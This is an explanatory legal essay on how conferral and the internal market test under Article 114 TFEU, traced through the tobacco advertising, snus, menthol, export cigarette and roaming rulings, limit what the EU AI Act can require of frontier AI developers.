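# How the EU's legal powers limit what it can require of frontier AI developers

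## How EU law gets its powers, and what Article 114 allows

The European Union (EU) consists of 27 countries, called member states, that have agreed by treaty to make some of their laws in common. Two treaties set out its powers. The Treaty on European Union (TEU) contains the general principles, and the much longer Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) covers the EU's powers subject by subject. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which applies in every member state. Some of the duties it imposes concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. How far the EU can extend such duties depends partly on politics and partly on what the treaties permit.

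The EU can legislate only where a treaty article gives it the power, whereas a national parliament can usually legislate on any subject its constitution does not rule out. Every EU law therefore names, in its opening lines, the article that authorizes it, which lawyers call its legal basis. The legal basis also determines the procedure for adopting the law, including how many governments have to agree. If the article does not fit the law, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can annul the law, even if its content is sensible.

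Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Mistral in France. The AI Act has a category for their models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) belongs in it. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises these models. According to *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, by the legal scholar Branka Marušić, the office was launched in February 2024, and its tasks include evaluating the risks of general-purpose models and investigating violations.

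### Conferral, subsidiarity and proportionality

Under the principle of conferral, the most basic of the principles in Article 5 TEU, the EU may act only within the powers that the member states have given it in the treaties, and only towards the aims the treaties set. The states keep all other powers, including any general power to protect the public from danger. The treaties also have no article on AI. Marušić points out that their drafters did not foresee the technology and conferred no express power over digital matters. A legislator concerned about dangerous models therefore has to use an article written for another purpose.

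Subsidiarity concerns whether the EU should use a power it has. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* explains that the principle applies in areas of shared competence, where both the EU and its members may legislate. The single market is one of these areas. Under Article 5(3), the EU may act in them only if the member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU, because of the scale or effects of the action, can do it better. Under a protocol to the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, national parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft, and the Commission must review it if objections reach a third of their votes. Subsidiarity does little to restrain laws that replace 27 sets of national rules with one, because no state can produce a common rule alone.

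Under the principle of proportionality, the content and form of EU action must not go beyond what its aim requires. EU judges ask whether a measure is suited to its aim and whether something less burdensome would have worked as well. They give the legislature wide latitude on technical and political questions, and usually intervene only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate. A ban on some kind of AI model would be vulnerable to challenge if an outside audit plainly removed the same risk with less burden on developers. The ban would be much more likely to survive if experts disagreed about whether audits work.

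Under Article 5(1), conferral governs the limits of the EU's powers, while subsidiarity and proportionality govern their use. Conferral therefore comes first: a law fails if no treaty article supports it, however modest, well designed or urgent it is.

### Article 114, paragraph by paragraph

Most EU technology law rests on Article 114 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. Its first paragraph allows the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, to adopt measures that bring national laws closer together, so long as those measures "have as their object the establishment and functioning of the internal market". The treaty's term for this is approximation, but it is usually called harmonisation, which means replacing differing national rules with common EU rules. Article 26 of the treaty defines the internal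 market as an area without internal frontiers where goods, persons, services and capital can move freely.

This power is defined by its purpose rather than its subject matter. The EU can harmonise rules on toys, chemicals, phone charges or software because companies trade all of these across borders. Marušić calls it a functional power and reports a worry that the scholar Stephen Weatherill named "competence creep": if almost anything can be linked to the market, the main limit on the power becomes the legislature's own discretion. The Court has responded with an internal market test, which requires a law to genuinely aim to remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition, existing or likely.

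Article 114(1) applies "save where otherwise provided in the Treaties", so a more specific article takes precedence where one covers the matter. It also allows "measures" without restricting their form. The legislature can therefore choose a directive, which sets a result that each state then writes into its own law, or a regulation like the AI Act, which binds people and companies directly.

Article 114(2) excludes taxes, the free movement of persons, and the rights and interests of employees. A levy on the computing power that developers use for training would be a fiscal provision, so it would have to be based on another article. A law whose main aim was to give the staff of AI companies new rights against their employers would very probably need another basis too.

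Article 114(3) requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection when it proposes a harmonising law that concerns health, safety, the environment or consumers, and to take account of new developments "based on scientific facts". Parliament and the Council need only "seek to achieve this objective". A law about trade can therefore be strict about danger. In *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), a dispute over the EU's firearms rules, the Court of Justice confirmed that safety may be a decisive factor in the legislature's choices, provided that the conditions for using Article 114 are met. Paragraph 3 governs how protective a market law should be, but gives the EU no separate power to pursue safety where the market does not need common rules.

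Paragraphs 4 to 10 deal with exceptions and safeguards, mainly the narrow conditions under which a member state may keep or introduce its own rules after the EU has harmonised a field.

### How the Court judges the choice

The Court does not rely on the legislature's own claim about which article authorises a law, since the legislature could then name whichever article had the easiest procedure. Under the Court's settled formula, which it repeated in the firearms case, the choice of legal basis must rest on objective factors that judges can review, including the law's aim and content. To assess the aim in that case, the judges read the recitals (the numbered reasons that precede an EU law's articles) and the documents from the law's preparation. To assess the content, they examined what each article regulated.

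Many laws have more than one aim, so the Court looks for the main one. If one purpose or component is dominant and the other is incidental, the law must rest on the single article that the dominant one requires.

In 1999 the Court applied this test and ruled that the market article was the wrong basis for a law. The law organised cooperation between national authorities and the Commission on customs and agricultural rules. It plainly concerned goods that cross borders, and the Commission argued that it belonged under Article 114's predecessor. But the Court found that the law's aim and specific content, taken as a whole, were the fight against fraud, according to the passage reproduced by Lexploria, a case-law database. Protecting the EU's own finances was an independent objective, which did not follow from the existence of a customs union. Even a close connection with trade did not make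 trade the law's object, so the Council had been right to use the treaty's reserve power, today's Article 352, instead.

A law can have two legal bases only in exceptional cases, when it pursues several aims that are inseparably linked and none is secondary to another. The Court applied this rule in a 2006 judgment on the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty about trade in hazardous chemicals. The Council had approved the convention under the environment article alone. The Court held that the trade side was just as essential, and annulled the decision because it lacked the second basis. The procedures under the two articles must also be compatible. In a 1991 case on titanium dioxide waste, the Court refused a double basis because unanimity in the Council would have deprived Parliament's role in the procedure of its substance. It chose the market article alone.

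The EU is more likely to tighten the AI Act than to replace it, so it matters whether judges assess an amendment by itself or together with the law it amends. In the firearms case, the Czech Republic wanted the amendment judged in isolation. Hungary supported that position and warned that the purposes of the old law could otherwise be used to justify new rules that needed a different Treaty article and a different vote. The Court disagreed. It said it must also consider the existing law, because if it judged the amendment alone, the legislature could reach the same result by repealing the old law and adopting a new one that included the changes. This reasoning is logical but does not fully answer Hungary's concern, because a legislature that already has a valid market law can add to it with somewhat less justification than a first law in the same field would need.

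### Majority voting and unanimity

Article 114 uses the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Commission proposes a law and Parliament and the Council must both agree to it. The Council needs only a qualified majority, which means at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four governments.

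Other articles give each government a veto. Like Article 114, Article 115 lets the EU harmonise national laws that affect the internal market, but it requires the Council to be unanimous, Parliament is only consulted, and the result can only be a directive. The EU could not have based the AI Act on Article 115, because the Act is a regulation. Article 352, the reserve power from the fraud case, also requires unanimity.

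The Commission and Parliament favour Article 114 because it covers almost any product or service, allows directly binding rules, makes Parliament an equal partner and lets a law pass over the objections of a few governments. The voting rule mattered in the negotiations over the AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, then known as foundation models. Any one of them could have stopped the law if it had required unanimity, but under Article 114 the three needed a fourth government to block it.

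The same advantages give governments on the losing side a reason to attack the legal basis. Denmark did so over the EU's 2022 directive on minimum wages, which only Denmark and Sweden had voted against, according to *Minimum Wages in Soft Grasp*, Hurst's commentary on the judgment. The directive rested on the EU's power over working conditions, which requires only a qualified majority. Denmark argued that the directive also regulated the collective representation of workers, which requires unanimity, so Denmark's vote alone should have blocked it. In November 2025 the Court applied the main-aim test and rejected the argument, finding that the directive's main purpose was better living and working conditions and that promoting collective bargaining was a means to that end. The case did not involve Article 114, but the method is the same. To succeed, an outvoted government has to show that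 a component that would need unanimity under another legal basis is an aim in its own right.

### Challenging a law in court

The direct way to challenge an EU law is an action for annulment. Article 263 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012) allows a member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission to ask the Court to annul a law on several grounds, including "lack of competence". These applicants need not show that the law harms them. A company must show that a law of this kind concerns it directly and individually. Since the 1960s the Court has read "individually" very strictly, requiring that the law affect the company because of something that sets it apart from everyone else. A frontier developer would probably fail this test because, although such developers are few, the AI Act defines their category by general criteria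 that any newcomer could meet.

The action must also start within two months. For a measure published in the EU's Official Journal, the Court's rules add 14 days, as Mertel (2023) notes in *Direct Actions before the General Court*, and another ten to allow for distance. The AI Act appeared there on 12 July 2024, so the period for a direct challenge ended in early October 2024.

Challenging an EU law in court does not by itself suspend it. The Czech Republic asked the Court to suspend the firearms rules while its case was pending, but the Court's Vice-President refused because the Czech government had not shown urgency. A successful challenge may also annul only part of a law. In the minimum wage case, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, proposed annulling the whole directive. The judges instead annulled one paragraph listing criteria for setting wages, the phrase that referred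 to it, and half a sentence that stopped automatic adjustments from lowering the minimum wage, according to the official notice of *Kingdom of Denmark v European Parliament, Council of the European Union* (2026). The rest of the directive stayed in force. Similarly, an AI law with one duty that exceeds the EU's powers could lose only that duty, if the rest of the law can stand without it.

Once the two months have passed, a challenge has to come through another dispute, such as a case in a national court. Under Article 267 TFEU, a national judge who needs to know whether an EU law is valid can ask the Court of Justice. National judges may reject a challenge themselves, but only the Court of Justice can declare an EU law invalid, as it held in 1987 in *Foto-Frost*, summarised by the research centre CVCE. Companies have used this route against market laws. Vodafone and other mobile operators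 contested the EU's caps on roaming charges in the English High Court. That court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which upheld the caps in 2010.

The other way is the plea of illegality. Under *Article 277*, in EUR-Lex's text of 2016, any party to a case in which a general EU act is at issue may argue that the act is unlawful and should not apply, even after the time limit for challenging it has expired. *The Plea of Illegality as a Legal Remedy* (2024) explains that someone typically contests an individual decision and, in the same case, attacks the general rule on which it rests. This route suits a frontier developer best because the Commission, through the AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself. A fine would therefore be a decision addressed to the company, which would have standing to challenge it. The company could then plead that the duty it was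 fined for breaching lay outside Article 114. If it won, the Court would annul the fine. The provision would formally remain in force, but the Commission could hardly go on enforcing it.

A doubtful duty may therefore stand untested for years, and its first serious examination may come when the AI Office tries to use it.

### The legal basis of the AI Act

The AI Act cites two treaty articles as its legal basis, Article 114 TFEU and Article 16 TFEU. Article 16 lets the EU make rules on the protection of personal data, and the act's third recital ties it to only a few specific rules on police use of AI, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces. The duties of frontier developers are not among those rules, so in practice they depend on Article 114 alone.

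The legislature therefore gave reasons related to the market. In passages of the same recital that Marušić quotes, it observed that some member states had "already explored the adoption of national rules" on AI, and that diverging rules could fragment the market and leave companies less certain of the law. She considers this a sound use of Article 114 to the extent that the act actually prevents such divergence. She also notes that an opponent could argue that the act's true purpose is to protect fundamental rights and that harmonisation is incidental. Someone challenging the duties on catastrophic risk would make the same argument, with public safety in place of fundamental rights.

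In July 2026 Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation's preamble cites Article 114 and no other specific article. Its first recital lists the AI Act's aims in an order that suits that legal basis. Improving how the internal market works comes first, then wider use of AI that people can trust, and then the strong protection of health, safety and fundamental rights that must accompany them.

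A law's legal basis affects how the Court interprets it after it has passed. When a provision is unclear, the Court reads it in light of the law's purpose, and the legal basis is good evidence of that purpose. If the wording allows two readings, the Court also prefers the one that is compatible with the treaties. Both principles would weigh against reading the AI Act to give developers duties with little connection to any market, even if the text allowed it.

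The 2026 amendment includes a rule tied closely to the market. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Although hardly anyone would defend such material, the recitals limit the ban, for companies that supply these systems, to placing them on the market or putting them into service. They add that the ban should not stop anyone from developing the technical capability. The recitals do not attribute this limit to Article 114, and the legislature may have had practical reasons for it, such as leaving room for research.

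## The tobacco advertising ban that the Court struck down

Most of the internal market test comes from *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000). The Court annulled a directive that banned almost all tobacco advertising in the EU, because the treaty's market article (then Article 100a, later 95, now 114) did not support it. The Court had never before annulled a harmonising law for exceeding that power, as Weatherill explains in *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* (2011). The directive's supporters mainly wanted to protect health, but they had to use a power over trade, as would a legislator worried about dangerous AI models.

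### What the directive banned and why Germany sued

Directive 98/43, which Parliament and the Council adopted in July 1998, banned advertising and sponsorship that directly or indirectly promoted tobacco. The ban covered magazine and cinema advertisements, branded parasols and ashtrays at cafés, and free gifts. The directive also restricted the use of cigarette brand names on other goods. Companies could still advertise to the tobacco trade and in shops that sold tobacco. Germany calculated that advertising in shops made up only 2 per cent of the industry's advertising budget, so the ban was close to total in practice.

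Germany had lost the vote in the Council, where the directive needed only a qualified majority, and it went to court that October. British tobacco manufacturers also challenged the directive, through the High Court in London. Germany raised seven objections, but the Court of Justice needed to decide only whether the directive had a proper legal basis.

Germany argued that there was hardly any cross-border trade to protect. Posters, cinema spots and ashtrays stayed in the country where companies used them. Publishers exported well under 5 per cent of magazines to other member states, and tobacco provided 0.04 per cent of German daily newspapers' advertising revenue in 1997. Even Belgium and Ireland, which banned tobacco advertising in their own press, let in foreign papers that carried it. Germany also argued that the directive's "centre of gravity" was public health, and the treaty expressly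 ruled out harmonising national laws to protect health.

Parliament and the Council, with support from the Commission, France, Finland and the United Kingdom, replied that advertising was already a European business. Agencies designed campaigns centrally but could not run the same one everywhere. Finland had banned direct tobacco advertising in 1976, yet in one month of 1996 the sports programmes on its three national television channels included four hours of it. The Commission added that differences between national laws affected where tobacco companies sponsored events, and that sports such as Formula 1 involved large sums.

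Advocate General Fennelly sided with Germany in June 2000. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of his opinion, he argued that a comprehensive ban did not benefit the internal market because it neither removed barriers to trade nor equalised conditions of competition.

### Why differences between national laws were not enough

The Court held that Article 114 is not a general power to regulate the internal market, because such a power would contradict both the article's wording and the principle of conferral. A law based on it must "genuinely have as its object" better conditions for the internal market. Nobody disputed that national advertising laws differed, but that was not enough to justify the directive. The Court reasoned that if differences between national rules and an "abstract risk" of obstacles were enough, judges could no longer meaningfully review the choice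 of legal basis. National laws differ on almost everything, and a lawyer can nearly always argue that a difference might one day hinder some trader.

The EU may act to prevent future obstacles, provided that they are likely and that the law is designed to prevent them. The Court applied this to newspapers and magazines. Germany had shown that no member state was blocking foreign papers because of their tobacco advertisements. But national laws were becoming steadily stricter because governments believed that advertising increased smoking, and the Court thought obstacles would probably follow. The EU could therefore have banned tobacco advertising in the press to keep newspapers and magazines moving across borders.

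That reasoning did not extend to posters, parasols, ashtrays and cinema spots. The Court found that banning tobacco advertising in these forms would "in no way help to facilitate trade in the products concerned". A magazine sold in ten countries must comply with ten advertising laws, so a common rule lets the publisher print one edition for all of them. An ashtray in a Munich café is subject only to German law. A common ban would reduce its maker's sales without making it easier to sell ashtrays in other countries.

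As an exception, the Court allowed a law to include provisions that do not help trade if they are necessary to stop people from circumventing those that do. It said it was "quite clear" that the ban on advertising on posters and ashtrays did not qualify, but did not explain why. This is probably because a cigarette company that moves its budget from magazines to posters is not evading a ban on magazine advertising. The magazines still circulate freely, and ensuring that they do was the only purpose that could justify banning advertising in them.

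Directive 98/43 was also defective because it did not guarantee that products complying with it could be sold in every member state. Harmonising laws usually include this guarantee, as an earlier directive on the tar in cigarettes did. Directive 98/43 instead expressly let member states adopt stricter rules to protect health, so a member state could still block a magazine that contained none of the tobacco advertisements the directive prohibited.

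### Why distortions of competition must be appreciable

Article 114 can also support a law that removes distortions of competition, even if no goods are stopped at a border. The Court required the distortion to be appreciable. Otherwise the EU's powers would be "practically unlimited", because almost any national rule affects some company's costs or sales.

Advertising agencies in countries with lenient laws had an advantage, since they could work on a larger scale and earn more. But the Court called the effect on competition remote and indirect. It contrasted this with the titanium dioxide industry, where different national rules on waste had directly changed production costs.

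Differences between national rules on tobacco sponsorship, by contrast, did cause an appreciable distortion. Some states allowed sponsorship and others prohibited it, so organisers moved certain sports events from one country to another, with considerable effects on the businesses that depended on them. The EU could have banned some forms of sponsorship to end this distortion, but the distortion did not justify a ban on all advertising.

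The Commission also argued that cigarette makers in countries with strict advertising rules could compete only on price. The Court replied that this restriction applied equally to every company in those countries, so it did not distort competition between them. The directive would have extended the same restriction across the whole EU, making it harder for a new brand to enter the market.

Parts of the directive could thus have been valid, but the Court annulled all of it. The Court later saved the rest of the minimum wage directive by deleting a few passages, but the tobacco directive contained one general prohibition, which the judges would have had to replace with a narrower one. They regarded that as the legislature's job. A legislature that is unsure of its powers therefore has good reason to put each prohibition in a separate provision.

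### Health as a motive

Germany relied on a treaty rule, now Article 168(5) TFEU, that bars the EU from harmonising national laws in order to protect and improve human health. The Court ruled that the EU may not use other articles to get around this rule. But the treaty also requires every EU policy to take account of health, so the Court held that if a law meets the conditions for using the market article, the legislature may rely on that article even where public health is "a decisive factor in the choices to be made". The Court later applied the same reasoning to safety in the firearms case.

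These statements are compatible because the Court did not try to establish the legislators' motives. According to Weatherill, the Commission had redrafted the proposal more than once to emphasise the market and play down health. The judges heard about this history but gave it no weight, and instead examined what the directive would do for trade. A market law is therefore not invalid just because a government proves that ministers cared mainly about safety, or valid just because ministers declared an interest in trade.

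This approach is slightly at odds with the Court's habit of looking for a law's main aim. The two may be reconcilable if the main aim matters most when judges must choose between two treaty articles that could each support the law. Here, no article allowed the EU to harmonise advertising law for the sake of health, so the directive could be valid only as a market law.

### The narrower ban and the cap on roaming charges

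Parliament and the Council tried again in 2003. *Directive 2003/33/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) rests on the same three treaty articles as the first directive, since renumbered, but bans much less. It covers tobacco advertising in the press, on the radio and online, and some sponsorship. Unlike the first directive, it also has a clause that bars member states from restricting products and services that comply.

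Germany sued again and lost. The Court's press release, *The Court dismisses the action brought by Germany* (2006), reports that differences between national laws already impeded trade when the directive was adopted. The judges read "printed publications" to mean only newspapers, magazines and similar publications, so the directive did not cover posters, telephone directories or a local club's bulletin. Once the conditions for a market law were met, it did not matter that health may have prompted the legislature's choices.

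Germany had also complained that the ban covered local papers that never cross a border. The Court answered that a law under this article need not have an actual link with cross-border trade in every situation it covers, and that exempting local papers would have left the scope of the ban uncertain. This is sensible, since nobody can draw a firm line between a regional paper and a national one. It also makes the power considerably wider, because once a category of products is traded across borders, the EU can regulate even the products in that category that are sold within a single country.

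The Vodafone case of 2010, about the EU's caps on charges for mobile calls made and received abroad, shows how far the Court will accept predictions. The average call cost €1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of providing the wholesale service, according to the Court's press release, *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010). The EU had power to act under Article 114 because of how governments were likely to respond to the high prices, not because of the prices alone.

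Governments were under pressure to lower prices, and the Court thought it likely that they would do so in different ways. National measures would probably have lowered retail prices without limiting the wholesale charge, which a customer's own operator pays to the foreign network. Operators could then have faced uncapped wholesale charges while their retail prices were capped. The Court held that the EU could act first to prevent the resulting distortions.

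The prediction was open to doubt. Weatherill reports an argument that governments were unlikely to cap roaming charges, because caps would hurt their own companies while protecting only foreign customers. The Court did not address this argument in its judgment. Advocate General Maduro also thought the conditions for preventive harmonisation were not met, though he would have upheld the caps for another reason.

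### The internal market test as a list of questions

Taken together, the three judgments produce a test that a lawyer can apply to any proposed law under Article 114:

1. Do national laws on the subject differ, or are they likely to?
2. Do those differences hinder the free movement of goods or services, or appreciably distort competition, or are they likely to?
3. Does the proposed law actually help to remove or prevent those obstacles or distortions? It is much easier to answer yes if products that comply can then be sold in every member state.
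4. If part of the law does not help, is that part necessary to stop people from circumventing the rest?

A motive such as health or safety does not count against the law at any stage. A law that passes must still be proportionate, respect subsidiarity and comply with fundamental rights.

### A worked example: a ban on publishing dangerous research

Suppose the EU banned AI companies from publishing research on dangerous capabilities, such as tests of how well a model can plan a cyberattack or help someone make a pathogen. If no member state had such a ban or was preparing one, the EU rule would fail. National laws would not differ, and the possibility that a parliament will one day pass a ban is the kind of abstract risk that the Court rejected as a justification in 2000.

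The answer would change if France had adopted a ban and Germany were debating a different one. The EU could then show that national laws were diverging, but it would still have to explain how this affected trade. It could probably do so for scientific journals and subscription databases, because they sell across borders and a state with a strict law might block them. Papers that a company posts free on its own website are a harder case, because the treaty defines services as things normally provided for payment.

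An argument based on competition would be weak. A company that can publish may attract better researchers and win more trust from customers, but this advantage resembles that of the advertising agencies, which the Court found too remote. Evidence that companies were moving laboratories out of strict countries would be much more persuasive, as the relocation of sports events was.

Even if national laws diverged, a complete ban would probably fail because it would not help any publication cross a border. It would outlaw throughout the EU something that had been legal in most member states, as the ban on branded ashtrays did.

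The exception for circumvention would justify only a small part of a ban on papers about dangerous capabilities. If a valid EU law barred the sale of models that give instructions for making weapons, a developer might try to get around it by publishing the same instructions as a research paper, and the EU could plausibly prohibit that. But it could not use the exception to ban every such paper, including those that warn of the dangers.

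A better-drafted rule could list the details that authors must leave out, such as working attack code or laboratory protocols, and require every member state to admit publications that comply. This would resemble the 2003 directive, under which magazines can circulate if their publishers leave out tobacco advertisements. If the rule responded to real differences between national laws, I see no clear reason why it would fail the market test.

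The rule would still face an objection under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects both expression and scientific research. In 2006 the Court dismissed a similar objection to the advertising ban because journalists remained free to write what they liked. The Court could not give the same answer here, because the rule would restrict what the researchers themselves could write.

### A drafting guide for legislators?

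Weatherill is troubled by how easy such repairs are, and argues that the case law has become a "drafting guide". The Court sets out a test, the legislature copies its wording into the recitals, and the Court later reads the recitals and finds that the law meets the test. The constitutional limit of the EU's power depends on words such as "genuinely", "likely" and "appreciable", which nobody has a way to measure. Weatherill asks how anyone could disprove a legislature's claim that obstacles were likely.

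His examples are hard to dismiss. When the Court upheld EU rules on food supplements in 2005, it cited a substantial number of complaints from businesses, but he found no sign that the judges had looked at any of them. In the roaming case, the Court relied on the recitals, the Commission's own documents and its statements at the hearing, although the Commission had proposed the law and so was not a neutral source. The AI Act contains a similar recital about national rules under consideration.

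Weatherill argues that the treaty's idea of an internal market is so broad that it gives courts little firm basis for overruling the legislature, so he does not put most of the blame on the judges. He places more hope in political checks, particularly by national parliaments.

One can reply to this criticism that the test still shapes what laws contain, and Weatherill's own account supports this. The legislature confined the 2003 directive to what the Court had indicated it would accept, and dealt with matters such as ashtrays in a non-binding recommendation. Because of these limits, Germany could still allow cigarette billboards, and did so until 2022. The ruling may also have helped to preserve the power. *Scope of EC harmonising powers revisited*, written while a European convention was preparing treaty reform in the early 2000s, suggests that the convention's members agreed to keep the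 market article largely because the Court had set limits to it.

Both sides have a point, because judges can check some parts of the test much better than others. They can check whether posters cross borders or whether a law lets compliant products circulate, but they are much less able to check a forecast of what national parliaments will do. The test therefore limits the scope of a law more than the decision to legislate.

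As of early 2026, the 1998 directive was the only harmonising law the Court had annulled for failing the internal market test. Weatherill's survey, which ends in 2011, includes one similar case. In 2006 the Court annulled a Council decision approving an agreement to give airline passengers' data to the American authorities, because the transfers concerned public security and criminal law. In 2009 it upheld a directive that made telecommunications companies store data for use against crime, because that law regulated the companies and did not regulate police work.

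Later challenges to EU laws on short selling and firearms also failed. Hungary has since contested the internal market legal basis of the European Media Freedom Act, and the case was still pending in January 2026, according to the civil liberties organisation Liberties (2026).

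## Bans on tobacco products and on making them for export

The Court has repeatedly ruled that the EU can sometimes use Article 114 to ban a product, even though a ban ends trade in it. Most of these rulings concerned tobacco and came after the Court had objected to the 1998 ban on branded ashtrays because that ban did nothing for trade in ashtrays. The tobacco cases are the closest precedents for a law that would keep the most dangerous AI models off the European market.

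### Oral tobacco

Snus is finely ground tobacco, sold loose or in small pouches, that users place between the gum and the lip. In 1992 the EU banned the sale of snus and similar products, but not traditional chewing tobacco. It renewed the ban in 2001 and 2014. Sweden, where snus has a long history, obtained an exemption when it joined in 1995, but it has to keep snus off the market in the other member states.

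In September 2002 the authorities in the German district of Herford ordered the tobacco company Arnold André to stop selling three brands of snus and to recall them. The company argued that the EU ban behind the order was invalid. The snus maker Swedish Match brought a similar challenge in London, and the Court rejected both on the same day.

In 1992, two member states had already banned oral tobacco, and a third had adopted a ban that was not yet in force. In *Arnold André GmbH & Co. KG v Landrat des Kreises Herford* (2004), the Court held that the EU could act because these bans obstructed free movement, given the large trade in tobacco between member states, and because growing public awareness of tobacco's dangers made further national restrictions likely. The Court also held that, depending on the circumstances, the EU may require every member state to admit a product, attach conditions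 to that duty, or prohibit the product "provisionally or definitively".

The Court did not explain how banning snus made trade in any product easier. Its adviser, Advocate General Geelhoed, had suggested that a ban makes the rules on related products cheaper to enforce and so improves the conditions for trading those products. Vincent Delhomme, in *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld by the Court* (2019), finds this argument unconvincing. He regards a ban on a whole class of products as a pure health measure, which the EU has no power to adopt, and thinks the Court should annul provisions that contribute nothing to the internal market.

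The criticism is fair, but companies wanted to sell snus across borders and national bans stopped them, whereas the ashtrays stayed in the country where cafés used them. The Court apparently thinks that replacing conflicting product rules with a single rule is good for the market in itself, even if that rule is a ban.

Arnold André also argued that the ban was disproportionate because the EU had justified it partly on the ground that snus causes mouth cancer, which some experts had doubted since 1999. The Court of Justice replied that experts still disagreed in 2001, and that snus in any case contains nicotine, which is toxic and addictive. It held that technical standards, warning labels or limits on sales to minors would not have the same preventive effect, because they would let a harmful product "gain a place in the market". Chewing tobacco, which has much the same composition and use,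 stayed legal, but the Court accepted this difference because snus was new to the markets concerned. In the London case, *Swedish Match AB and Swedish Match UK Ltd v Secretary of State* (2004), it added that the ban did not interfere disproportionately with the company's property or its freedom to do business.

Swedish Match challenged the snus ban again after it was renewed in 2014, this time without disputing that Article 114 allowed a ban. By then, the evidence showed that snus is less harmful than smoking, and the company argued that smokers could use it to quit. The Court upheld the ban in *Swedish Match AB v Secretary of State for Health* (2018). According to Delhomme, the judges reviewed the scientific evidence and found it unclear how far snus would help smokers quit, but found that legal sales would put new users at risk, especially young people. They left the decision on whether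 to ban snus to the legislature.

On the market aim, the Court reasoned that lifting the ban would lead member states to adopt different rules. This argument is weak because it would justify keeping almost any EU ban, however poor the original reasons for it. On subsidiarity, the Court similarly held that even if member states could protect health better on their own, separate national rules would defeat the market aim. Delhomme objects that the EU's own scientific advisers had found the link between smokeless tobacco and quitting smoking to vary between populations, which is a health reason for letting each country decide.

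### Flavoured cigarettes

The 2014 directive also banned cigarettes and rolling tobacco with a "characterising flavour", meaning a clearly noticeable smell or taste other than tobacco, such as vanilla or menthol. Poland, where menthol cigarettes were a significant business, asked the Court to annul the ban for menthol. Poland argued that national rules on menthol did not differ and that nobody had shown they were likely to diverge.

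The Court held in *Poland v. EU* (2016) that the EU only needed to show that national rules differed, or probably would, on flavoured tobacco as a whole rather than on menthol alone, because all the flavours similarly mask the harshness of smoke and encourage people to start and continue smoking. Some member states had lists of permitted or prohibited flavourings, which differed from each other, and other states had no specific rules.

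The Court relied on non-binding guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention to show that the differences would probably grow. The guidelines recommend that countries prohibit or restrict ingredients that make tobacco more palatable, but let each country decide how. The Court inferred that, without an EU law, governments would probably have adopted different rules from one another. An international recommendation can therefore be evidence that national laws will diverge, even before most parliaments have acted on it.

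The ban on flavours also has a clearer link with trade than the ban in the snus cases. It limits what cigarettes may contain, and manufacturers that comply gain a more uniform market for the cigarettes they can still sell. In the parallel *Philip Morris* case, the Court of Justice said the ban's purpose was to ensure the free movement of tobacco products in general.

Poland and others proposed milder measures, but the Court rejected each one. It found that a higher age limit would not make menthol less attractive to people above that age, and that shops could easily evade it. Information campaigns would leave the differences between national laws in place. A warning label would not stop the flavour itself from encouraging people to smoke.

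The Court also considered the economic cost. The legislature had allowed menthol cigarettes to stay on the market until May 2020, and the Commission expected the ban to reduce cigarette consumption by only 0.5 to 0.8 per cent over five years. The judges took this as a sign that the burden on the industry was tolerable, and they were satisfied that the legislature had weighed health against the economic cost. A critic could equally say that the small reduction shows how little the ban would do for health.

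### Cigarettes made for export

The EU has also used its power to regulate the internal market to limit what factories make for customers outside the EU. A 2001 directive capped each cigarette at 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. The caps applied to all cigarettes made in the EU, including those for export. British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco challenged the directive, and Germany, Greece and Luxembourg joined them in opposing the export rule.

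In *The Queen v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), the Court upheld the rule by the following steps:

1. The caps on cigarettes sold in the EU were valid. Three member states had already limited nicotine, others were considering it, and the directive guaranteed that cigarettes within the caps could circulate freely.
2. The cap on exports did not directly improve the internal market, as the Court conceded.
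3. The cap on exports could still be valid under the exception for circumvention from the tobacco advertising case.
4. If factories in the EU made stronger cigarettes for export, smugglers could bring them back, or divert them before they left. Smokers who could no longer buy their usual cigarettes legally would be tempted to buy them.
5. A ban on manufacture prevents this at the source, which border controls cannot do as effectively.

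The evidence for the fourth step was thin. Germany and Luxembourg pointed out that most illegally imported cigarettes came from factories outside the EU. The Court accepted that people smuggle cigarettes mainly to avoid tax, and that nobody could say exactly how many EU-made cigarettes came back into the EU. But it considered the cigarette market especially prone to illegal trade and thought making prohibited cigarettes inside the EU would probably increase the risk.

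The argument depends entirely on goods reaching the EU market. If no exported cigarettes could return, the cap would protect only smokers in other countries. The tobacco companies said this was its real aim, which Article 114 could not have supported. But the Court required only a plausible risk of return, not proof that many cigarettes were already returning.

The judgment also concerned a ban on describing cigarettes as "light" or "mild" on the packet. Britain, France and other governments wanted the ban to cover exports too, but the Court of Justice held that it applied only to packets for sale in the EU, because market rules in principle concern only products for the internal market. The legislature had expressly extended the caps to exports after assessing the risk of circumvention, but had not done so for the ban on descriptions. The Court also observed that a smuggled packet with a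 misleading label does not necessarily pose the same risk as a smuggled cigarette with too much tar. The Court was interpreting the directive, so the EU might still be able to regulate labels on exports, but it would have to do so expressly and explain how the exports threatened its own market.

### Scientific uncertainty and the precautionary principle

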